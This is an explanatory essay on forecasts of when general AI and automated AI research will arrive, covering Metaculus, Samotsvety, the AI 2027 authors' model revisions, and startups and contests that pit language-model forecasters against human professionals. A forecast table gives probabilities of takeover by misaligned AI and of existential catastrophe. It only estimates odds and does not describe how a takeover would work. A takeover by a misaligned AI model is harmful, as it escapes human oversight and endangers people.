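The largest change came early in the period. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reports that the median for the harder question fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. By October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033. It then moved earlier again, to September 2032 in Metaculus's March 2026 figures and to 8 November 2030 by late October 2026.

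Metaculus's median forecast for the easier milestone, weakly general AI, was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025. Two months later, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 17 October 2027. The date had moved to August 2028 by July 2026, then back to 3 September 2027 by late October. For part of this time, forecasters were moving the easier milestone later and the harder one earlier. One possible reason is that nobody has much incentive to put a single system through the question's odd set of tests, so the date can move later even while AI improves quickly.

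The latest forecast for the easier question puts a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed when Metaculus displayed it. Some users may not have updated their forecasts. But the early rules date the achievement from the first public description of a system that judges later accept, so some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists.

Dates from different questions don't fit together into a single timeline. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer is 28.1 months. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives about January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Adding medians is a rough method, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question (357, compared with about 1,900), but this order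 would still make no sense if the questions described successive stages of the same process. A superintelligent program without good robot hands could fail the harder test for general AI, and a system that passed all four of the easier tests could still be useless for most jobs.

### Samotsvety's eleven forecasters

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on the forecasting platform INFER. They later invited others, mostly people with very strong records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Lifland surveyed the group about AI in 2022, partly because the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, had asked for forecasts. The results below are from Samotsvety (2022). The second column of figures covers the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

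| Question | All 11 | Five less involved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The first two forecasts assume that no other catastrophe comes first. In the last three, AGI means AI that transforms the world, economically or otherwise, as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labor would.

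Lifland removed the highest and lowest forecast on each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Suppose five people had put the chance of takeover at 3%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 91.5%. Dropping the extremes leaves odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 1. The cube root of their product is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. This method keeps one extreme answer from dominating the result, but it also hides how widely the forecasts differed, in this example from 3% to 91.5%.

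The 38% for existential catastrophe is also far above the estimate from superforecasters in that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 on the same assumption about AGI. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Selection probably contributed, because Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, which made it more sympathetic to effective altruism. Its less involved members gave lower estimates of risk on both questions, though their 23% is still far above 1%.

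The group updated its timelines in January 2023 at the request of the research organization Epoch AI. Samotsvety (2023) gives eight individual forecasts. Members put the chance of AGI by 2030 at between 20% and 40%, with an average of 31%. The years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041 and a median of 2038. Two late answers, 2050 and 2060, raised the average considerably.

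The group had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, and four months later it gave nearly the same chance by 2030. Members attributed the change to having thought more about the subject and used the latest AI systems. But they had also changed their definition of AGI to a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. A system could do that long before it transformed the economy, so we can't tell from the published figures how much of the change came from members changing their minds.

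Epoch AI rated the group's forecast the best of the judgment-based timelines in its review. Epoch was assessing the method and the people, since nobody could yet check whether the forecast was right.

### From Samotsvety to *AI 2027*

Lifland later joined Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at the AI Futures Project. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of how AI would develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as largely accurate, with some mistakes, such as dating US limits on chip exports to mid-2024 instead of late 2022. The blog's author also worked on the sequel, *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent.

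Lifland, a successful forecaster at Samotsvety, moved his effort to a single subject. He was not replaced by a machine, and has attributed the move to a change in what he finds useful. He now prefers thinking deeply about a problem and introducing new ways of looking at it over collecting numbers from many people who each spend little time on a question. He still expects that older kind of forecasting to become more useful as AGI gets closer and researchers can ask more concrete questions about it.

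The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In its scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. Each improvement then speeds up the next. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

Many readers took the AI 2027 scenario for the authors' central forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, its dates were earlier than the authors' medians, and Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. After news articles covered their later revisions, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) to correct common misunderstandings about how far their views had moved.

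### How the model turns a trend into a date

The project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The original version of the project's model uses the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when this will happen.

The model first relates time horizons to "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in software. A forecaster then chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, which gives a target amount of effective compute. The model then projects how quickly companies will reach that target as they add chips and researchers and AI starts to speed up the research. Running the model many times with different inputs gives a range of dates.

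A simpler calculation leaves out effective compute and assumes that the time horizon doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

In April 2026, the best system had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours at 80% success. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder was one year, or roughly 2,000 hours of work. That is about 1,333 times as long, or about 10.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, reaching it would take about 42 months, until October 2029.

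The table repeats the calculation with the values that Kokotajlo used before and after his April revision.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | October 2031 | April 2030 |
| 1 year of work | January 2031 | October 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had decided that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The doubling time is estimated from measurements, though the fit is debatable, while the required horizon is a judgment about a system that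 doesn't exist yet.

Even with the new values, the simple calculation gives a date more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median. The full model allows the doublings to speed up. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 10.4 doublings take about 27 months and end in mid-2028. The 10% is only an illustration, but the date depends heavily on the assumed speed-up, which a few years of data can't settle.

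### Why the authors added other methods

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of this in August, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and different answers can lead to very different dates.

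They therefore added two other methods. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. For the amount above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

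But present-day uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated 4x on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2x gives May 2029, and 4x gives September 2027. The estimated growth rate is uncertain too. It relies on comparing Anthropic's 4x with an earlier figure of 1.25x, but the earlier figure was the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from another survey. Kokotajlo used a much slower growth rate than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to colleagues.

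The third method relates AI companies' revenue to their models' abilities, then extends the relationship to the revenue the authors would expect once an Automated Coder exists. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that companies may be paying for trials that don't last, or spending money their suppliers lent them. The authors partly allow for such problems. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year, but they expected a slowdown and assumed current growth of five to seven times a year.

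All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unknowingly leaned toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own numbers for it. Its members also adjust the model's answers by hand. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too confident.

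The August update also changed what the dates mean. The authors had not been clear about whether they were allowing for governments or companies slowing AI down, and they decided to forecast development at the fastest pace technically possible. Their medians are therefore earlier than a forecast of the actual date should be, unless a deliberate slowdown is impossible.

### The November revision

In August, the forecasters said their timelines had shortened only slightly and they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, they made a much bigger change. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put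 AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the new dates don't directly replace April's medians. For the same milestone, Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

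In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He also reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration like this. Kokotajlo's original range may have been too narrow, though events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen. Some of the evidence behind the revision isn't public. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration can last.

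### Objections to the project's forecasts

Critics of the first version of the model argued that it mostly put its authors' beliefs into mathematical form, so it gave people who doubted a rapid takeoff no reason to change their minds. That version gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland kept his own median at 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that the later date looked more accurate. He still adds time for unknown errors, but less than before, because he thinks the authors have tested the new model better.

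FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other authors did.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single time horizon to extrapolate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tests, AI's horizon at 50% success is about 20 times longer on a class of software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and perhaps two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, which would shift the simple calculation by 17 months.

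Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside companies is the better guide. Data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. The AI Futures Project's use of uplift and revenue partly answers this objection, since neither depends on test tasks. But its November revision draws mainly on Anthropic, which Naam largely leaves out because it hasn't published comparable data. The two sides may be describing different companies as well as interpreting the evidence differently.

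Comparing the scenario with events hasn't settled the argument. Earlier in 2026, the authors calculated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centers had raised the average. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. In August, the project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It said part of the shortfall in uplift arose because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

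### Whether short-range skill carries over

Samotsvety's members and Lifland first drew attention for forecasts about subjects other than AI timelines. Samotsvety warned that its record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. That record justifies giving their AI timelines extra weight only if forecasting timelines requires similar skills.

There is good reason to think that some skill carries over. Someone who has made hundreds of scored forecasts has had to learn how often the events they give an 80% chance actually happen, and to revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. These habits should help with any uncertain question. Much of a timeline also consists of shorter-term forecasts, such as how fast time horizons will grow next year or how much companies will spend on chips. The closer the predicted date, the more the timeline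 depends on these shorter-term forecasts.

But short-term questions are worst at testing the inputs that influence a timeline most. No past record shows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or how much automated research will accelerate further research. Forecasters can't practice on such questions and learn from the results. Lifland seemed to recognize this in 2022, when he ranked whose forecasts of AI risk he would trust. First came people with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on the subject, then Samotsvety, then superforecasters. He gave little weight to Metaculus, guessing that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk.

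In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried people were about the distant future. Lifland later helped run a survey in which hundreds of people predicted AI progress over the following year. Those who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, though the survey covered only one year and its questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. For now, accuracy on short-term questions can help rule out careless forecasters, but it can't be used to choose between careful ones who expect AGI in 2028 and careful ones who expect it in 2045.

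The November forecasts can be tested much sooner, because they cover whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2027. But they assume that companies and governments won't deliberately slow AI development, so nobody will be able to score them if that happens before then.

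## FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen: companies that build language-model forecasters

FutureSearch, which co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, sells access to a program that makes forecasts. Two other startups, Mantic and Preseen, have built similar programs. A user types in a question, such as whether a bill will become law by June, and the program searches the web and returns a probability with an explanation. Such programs usually combine a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with prompts, search tools and extra steps. These companies are a good place to look for signs that AI is replacing human forecasters, who used to do this work from start to finish.

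### From a question to a probability

Metaculus runs a very simple forecaster to compare language models. The language model gets the question, its resolution criteria (the rules for what counts as a Yes), and a summary of recent news from a service called AskNews. The prompt, which Metaculus has published, describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes. It also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

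Stronger bots add more steps. The startup Cassi described its pipeline to the Forecasting Research Institute, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, summarizes it. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 contest for bots, has also published an overview. Metaculus relays the maker's account but doesn't claim that any part of it explains the win.

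A bot first has to work out exactly what the question means. GreeneiBot2 opens the links in the resolution criteria, takes screenshots of the pages and has GPT-5 interpret them. Bot makers report that their programs sometimes misread an open question as already resolved and submit a near-certain forecast. One developer lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units.

The program then breaks the question into smaller ones. To forecast whether a ceasefire will last until June, the program might look up recent violations, each side's reasons to resume fighting and how long earlier ceasefires lasted. Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, then discards results that are out of date or irrelevant. GreeneiBot2 runs several kinds of research at once, using AskNews, the search company Perplexity and a version of GPT-5 that can search the web.

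The investment firm Bridgewater found that its system, the AIA Forecaster, worked better when the model read its first search results before deciding what to look up next than with a fixed search. Metaculus (2026) cites this result in a synthesis of research on forecasting bots. In its survey of 39 bot makers from the fall 2025 contest, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher, though no search provider was reliably better than the others.

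Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, thinks more than 80% of forecasting is research on the present. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk, he recalls that the company's first forecaster, which it began building in 2023, got basic facts wrong on subjects such as the war in Ukraine. Any expert who read its reasoning could tell that it couldn't produce a good forecast.

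Some bots search for base rates and news separately. According to Metaculus, the bot that won its contest in the second quarter of 2025 wrote an "outside view" report on how often similar things happen and an "inside view" report on the details of the case. In the fall 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

A human forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future (2026) that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster used to think that hard-to-explain judgment was a large part of forecasting, but he now suspects that people often use judgment because a proper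 analysis would take too long.

He also says the programs can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability and can be too confident in their own reasoning. Schwarz says that when FutureSearch compared its best forecaster with a research agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the agent was worse at understanding politicians' motives. It could miss, for example, that a president badly needed a bill to pass before a conference to avoid embarrassment.

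### Combining and adjusting the answers

A language model can give a different probability each time it runs, so developers usually run it several times. Suppose five runs give 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The median is 15% and the mean is 19.4%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety used for its AI forecasts, gives 17.6%. The median gets a better Brier score than the mean if the event doesn't happen (0.023 compared with 0.038) and a worse one if it does (0.723 compared with 0.650).

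The best choice depends on why one run came out at 40%. If the model misread the question, the median rightly limits the effect of the mistake. But if that run found an important article that the others missed, the median discards the best evidence. Cassi therefore has another language model read the reasoning behind the forecasts and produce the final number. In the version Cassi described, the forecasts came from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a similar "supervisor" that reconciles conflicting forecasts.

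In early 2026, a simpler method tied with Cassi's pipeline on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Elon Musk's company xAI had a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model forecast each question eight times using some standard tools, then averaged the forecasts. The two systems used different models, so Cassi's extra steps may still have improved its forecasts.

Averaging forecasts helps more when their errors differ. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring 2026 contest, included Grok because its forecasts were less similar to the other models' forecasts. But adding weak forecasters eventually makes the combined forecast worse. When Metaculus pooled the contest's best bots, groups of two to ten did about equally well, and larger groups did worse.

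Many developers then adjust the combined number. The usual method, Platt scaling, compares past forecasts with outcomes and fits a correction:

new odds = *c* × (old odds)^*k*

If *c* is 1 and *k* is greater than 1, this is the extremizing that the Good Judgment Project applied to its human forecasts. With *k* = 1.5, a forecast of 15% becomes 6.9%. Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by an average of 0.016 in two of Metaculus's 2025 contests. Cassi skips this step because it found that current models are already well calibrated.

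Some bots also limit how extreme their forecasts can be, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A bot that misreads even one question in a hundred scores better by forecasting 97% than 99.9%.

When Cassi's forecast on a question from a prediction platform is far from the market price, a language model also reviews the disagreement and may change the forecast. This improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on these questions, so Cassi isn't breaking any rule. But the score partly reflects the human traders who set the price. It may overstate how well Cassi would do on questions that usually have no market price, such as whether a company's own product will launch on time.

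### Training on questions with known answers

A scaffold leaves the language model unchanged, but developers can also train the model to forecast, using questions that have already resolved. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each one against the outcome, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the better attempts. Suppose an event didn't happen and three attempts gave it 10%, 30% and 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so training pushes the model toward the first attempt and away from the third.

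The best score on a single question may come from luck. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% scores better than one of 60%, even if 60% was more sensible. Over thousands of questions the luck averages out, and the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving accurate probabilities. If the model instead earned a point whenever its forecast was on the right side of 50%, training would not teach it to distinguish 55% from 95%.

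The first well-known language-model forecasters date from 2024. Halawi and colleagues combined a language model with news searches, and Schoenegger and colleagues pooled several models into what they called a "silicon crowd". In 2025 and 2026, researchers put more effort into training. In papers covered by Metaculus's synthesis, Turtel and colleagues, the startup Lightning Rod and a group at the Max Planck Society trained small, openly available models on resolved questions. Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions excluded from its training, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model given only a prompt. The small models matched an earlier generation of commercial models, but not the best ones available at the time.

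Mantic got better results by starting with a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Training raised its baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic's experiments also suggested that the trained model was worth including alongside stronger ones because it made different mistakes. But these were past questions, and Metaculus's synthesis doesn't report how the trained model performs on live ones.

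One shortcut is to reward agreement with human forecasters, whose forecasts are available before a question resolves. Metaculus tried this by having software rewrite a prompt until the model's answers came close to the Community Prediction. In live forecasting, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Metaculus offers several explanations, such as out-of-date Community Predictions, but hasn't tested them.

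### Testing on the past, and how the answers leak

A company that changes its program may have to wait months for live questions to resolve before it can tell whether the change helped. In a backtest, the company instead uses questions that have already resolved, restricts the program to information from before a chosen date, and scores the forecasts immediately.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, with 1,907 questions. For each question, FutureSearch saved tens of thousands of web pages before the question resolved, and the program can search only these pages. Each forecast costs about $1 with a leading model, so a full run costs around $2,000, and the results arrive within hours.

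Comparing good forecasters takes many questions because their scores differ so little. FutureSearch's system beat Claude Opus 4.8, the best single model in its comparison, by 0.010 on 1,810 shared questions, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. With 99 questions, the number that bots and professionals shared in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, it would be about 0.013, which is larger than the lead.

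Later information can get into the test. A search engine may give the wrong date for an article, or a page from before the cutoff may contain a later update. The model may also have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore what it learned doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus cites a paper, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore what they had learned and models that had not learned it.

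Even a few leaks can matter when the claimed advantage is small. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest on ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results they checked. If leaks had given away the answers to 3% of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, they would have lowered a score of 0.111 to about 0.108. The actual effect may have been much smaller, since a leaked article doesn't always reveal the answer, but each forecast draws on many search results, which makes it more likely that at least one contained a leak.

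An earlier claim, by Phan and colleagues, relied on adjusting their system's forecasts but not the human crowd's. The system scored 0.0999 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after the researchers applied Platt scaling to its forecasts. Halawi informally tested the system on other questions and found that the result didn't hold.

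Metaculus therefore distrusts backtest-based claims that AI has matched superforecasters, though it thinks the AIA report handled the problems with backtesting best. The AIA team also ran a live test, but that test had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters. Lightning Rod calls its newer Foresight V4 the most accurate model it has ever tested, but this claim calls for the same caution because it is based on Polymarket questions that had already resolved.

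Backtests are more useful for choosing between versions of the same program, because a leak is likely to help both versions. Lightning Rod trained Foresight-32B on past questions, and the model later reached first place in a live sports contest. FutureSearch's servers block later documents regardless of the program's requests, and the company says its backtests produce rankings similar to those from live questions. It acknowledges that a team can gradually fit its program to the quirks of its own test, so it treats live tournaments as the final check. In mid-2026 its bot ranked first among 163 in Metaculus's summer contest.

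### How much the scaffold adds

These companies' products are worth buying only if they forecast better than an ordinary chatbot. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the fall 2025 contest, the five best bots with scaffolds beat Metaculus's simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so this lead equaled roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress.

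The nine-month estimate is biased in both directions. Metaculus picked the five bots because they finished at the top, and some were probably lucky, which makes scaffolds look better than they are. But the simple bot already gets a news summary and combines five forecasts, so the estimate leaves out what these steps contribute.

The number also relied on evidence that was about nine months old by July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published that month. Several people in the field told the blog that the number was too low. Scaffolds seem to have become more important over time. After the contest in early 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus concluded that the model mattered most and that everything else brought marginal gains. By the fall, 34 of the 39 developers in the survey were using a leading model, and differences between scaffolds became easier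 to see. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's simple bots finished in the top ten.

Changing the scaffold can also help one model and not another. FutureSearch ran GPT-5.5 in its own research software and in the agent-building software from the model's developer. The developer's software improved the score by 0.009 at about four times the cost. The same kind of switch made no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.8, and it made the forecasts slightly worse when the model's reasoning was set to maximum.

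A startup with a nine-month lead has to keep improving its scaffold, or its customers can get equally good forecasts from a general chatbot the following year. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the large AI companies will copy the startups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that two of these companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, already have systems that are statistically level with superforecasters on that benchmark. Hobbyists are competitive too. In the fall 2025 survey, development time had almost no correlation with scores, and some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build.

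### The people and the customers

Many of FutureSearch's staff came from human forecasting organizations. According to the company's *Company* page, Schwarz was Metaculus's chief technology officer before he founded FutureSearch in August 2023 with Lawrence Phillips, who had led Metaculus's AI team. Tom Liptay, the director of forecasting, held the same job at Metaculus. He was also chief financial officer of Good Judgment Inc. and is a superforecaster from Tetlock's original project. In mid-2026, seven of the 12 people on the page had worked at Metaculus. A November 2026 copy of the staff list no longer includes Phillips.

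Schwarz says the company first forecast the future of AI with people, then with people and AI together, and now with "much more just AI". This is direct evidence that AI is taking over forecasting work at one company, though he gives no figures, and a company that sells AI forecasts has an obvious reason to use them. Schwarz told Hürriyet Daily News that Liptay knows he is "not secure in his job" in the medium term, though Liptay was still on the staff list as of November.

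Before its forecaster was good enough to sell, FutureSearch sold research on the AI business to leading AI companies. It opened its platform to the public in early 2026. New users get $20 in free credit, enough for about four questions. Astral Codex Ten's author, invited by the company to try the program, asked whether the number of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. For $8, the program read 212 sources in five minutes and estimated a 7% chance. Preseen's program estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

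That agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that any of them is right, since all three could be relying on the same published research. The blogger isn't neutral either, since he and FutureSearch both worked on *AI 2027*. The price difference is clearer. He estimates that asking a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks. At $8, people can afford forecasts on questions that nobody would have paid a human team to answer, so some of the startups' sales may be new business rather than work taken from people.

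Preseen was in closed testing in July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News names its founders as Theo Summer and Veniamin Veselovsky. Veselovsky says hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane says some customers use his company's forecasts when making trades. Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and it has worked for the British government.

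Selling to other customers has been harder. Schwarz showed an early version of FutureSearch's forecaster to dozens of people, including managers at many kinds of business. To his surprise, they struggled to think of anything to ask, even though they made decisions every day that depended on what would happen next. Metaculus now thinks the main obstacle for AI forecasting is fitting it into products people use, rather than accuracy. Human forecasters had much the same problem in 2022. Making forecasts cheaper doesn't help managers work out which questions matter.

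### Why trading profits are weak evidence

Hürriyet Daily News reports that Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Astral Codex Ten had earlier reported almost the same story, with a figure of $2 million. Its author heard it from a founder in person and believed it, but neither article mentions an independent check.

If the claim is true, the trader probably had some real advantage beyond luck. The money grew about 54,000-fold, which is nearly 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. Someone who makes only fair bets, where the price equals the true probability, has at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. Millions of people use prediction markets, so a few could get that lucky, but few of those millions run AI forecasting companies.

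Schwarz says most of the AI programs that make money on Polymarket don't try to predict the future better than others. Some are market makers, which offer to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, and keep the difference when traders accept both offers. Others use arbitrage. If "yes" costs 40 cents on one site and "no" on the same event costs 55 cents on another, buying both costs 95 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. Still others react to news faster than people can.

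Traders also choose their questions, and they lose nothing by skipping hard ones, whereas a tournament bot that skips them gives up the chance to score on them. FutureSearch excludes markets in which insiders probably know the answer and those that resolve within ten days. This is sensible for an investor, but profits from the remaining markets can't show how accurate the forecaster would be on whatever question a customer asks.

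In February 2026, FutureSearch designed a simulated $100,000 Kalshi portfolio to test its forecasts against market prices. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* states that the company placed no real trades. FutureSearch's program forecast 153 markets and chose 24 positions where its forecast differed enough from the market price. In one, it put the chance of the US taking control of any part of Greenland before 2027 at 10%, while the market price implied 41%. A "No" contract therefore cost about 59 cents and had an expected value of 90 cents if the forecast was right.

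Only about half of the $100,000 could be invested, because too few contracts were for sale at acceptable prices. The largest gap between the program's forecast and the market price was on SpaceX launches, at 45% versus 6%, but only $60 worth of contracts was available. Four positions, with 31% of the invested money, depended largely on whether Jasmine Crockett would beat James Talarico in the Texas Democratic primary for the Senate, so that one election could determine most of the portfolio's gain or loss.

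FutureSearch has also made hundreds of trades with real money, but Schwarz says its profits fluctuate too much to prove anything. Astral Codex Ten reports a FutureSearch founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%. Schwarz is more cautious. The stock rankings the company published in August 2025 looked very good after ten months, but he points out that this is evidence about the method it used then, not about its current forecaster.

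A forecaster can make money while being less accurate than the market. The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than market prices on a set of heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Its forecasts must therefore have contained some information that the traders had missed, and someone could in principle have profited by betting on it, before fees. A customer who wanted one reliable probability would still have done better to use the market price.

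Profits like Summer's may also be hard to repeat. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that his program could not multiply the money by the same amount again over the next seven months, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people's programs were starting to compete for the rest.

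## Metaculus's contests between bots and professional forecasters

Since the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus has run contests in which bots all answer the same questions, so their results, unlike trading profits, don't depend on which markets they choose. In six of these contests, ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters answered some of the same questions. The professionals clearly won three of the first four comparisons. They also finished ahead in both 2026 comparisons, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

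### From a human crowd to an AI benchmark

Metaculus published its first comparison of bots and professionals in October 2024. In 2025 each quarterly tournament had $30,000 in prizes. Metaculus now runs three main tournaments a year, each with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions. It also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests, each with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions, so developers can get results quickly. Together the prizes come to roughly the $175,000 a year that Metaculus advertises.

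In February 2026 Metaculus grouped the tournaments, the comparisons with people and a new ranking of language models under the name FutureEval. For the ranking, Metaculus gives each major model the same short prompt on most of the site's open questions. It compares the models' logarithmic scores on the questions they share and converts the results into a "skill score", with OpenAI's GPT-4o set at zero. Only forecasts from a model's first year on the platform count, because models tend to forecast worse as their training data ages.

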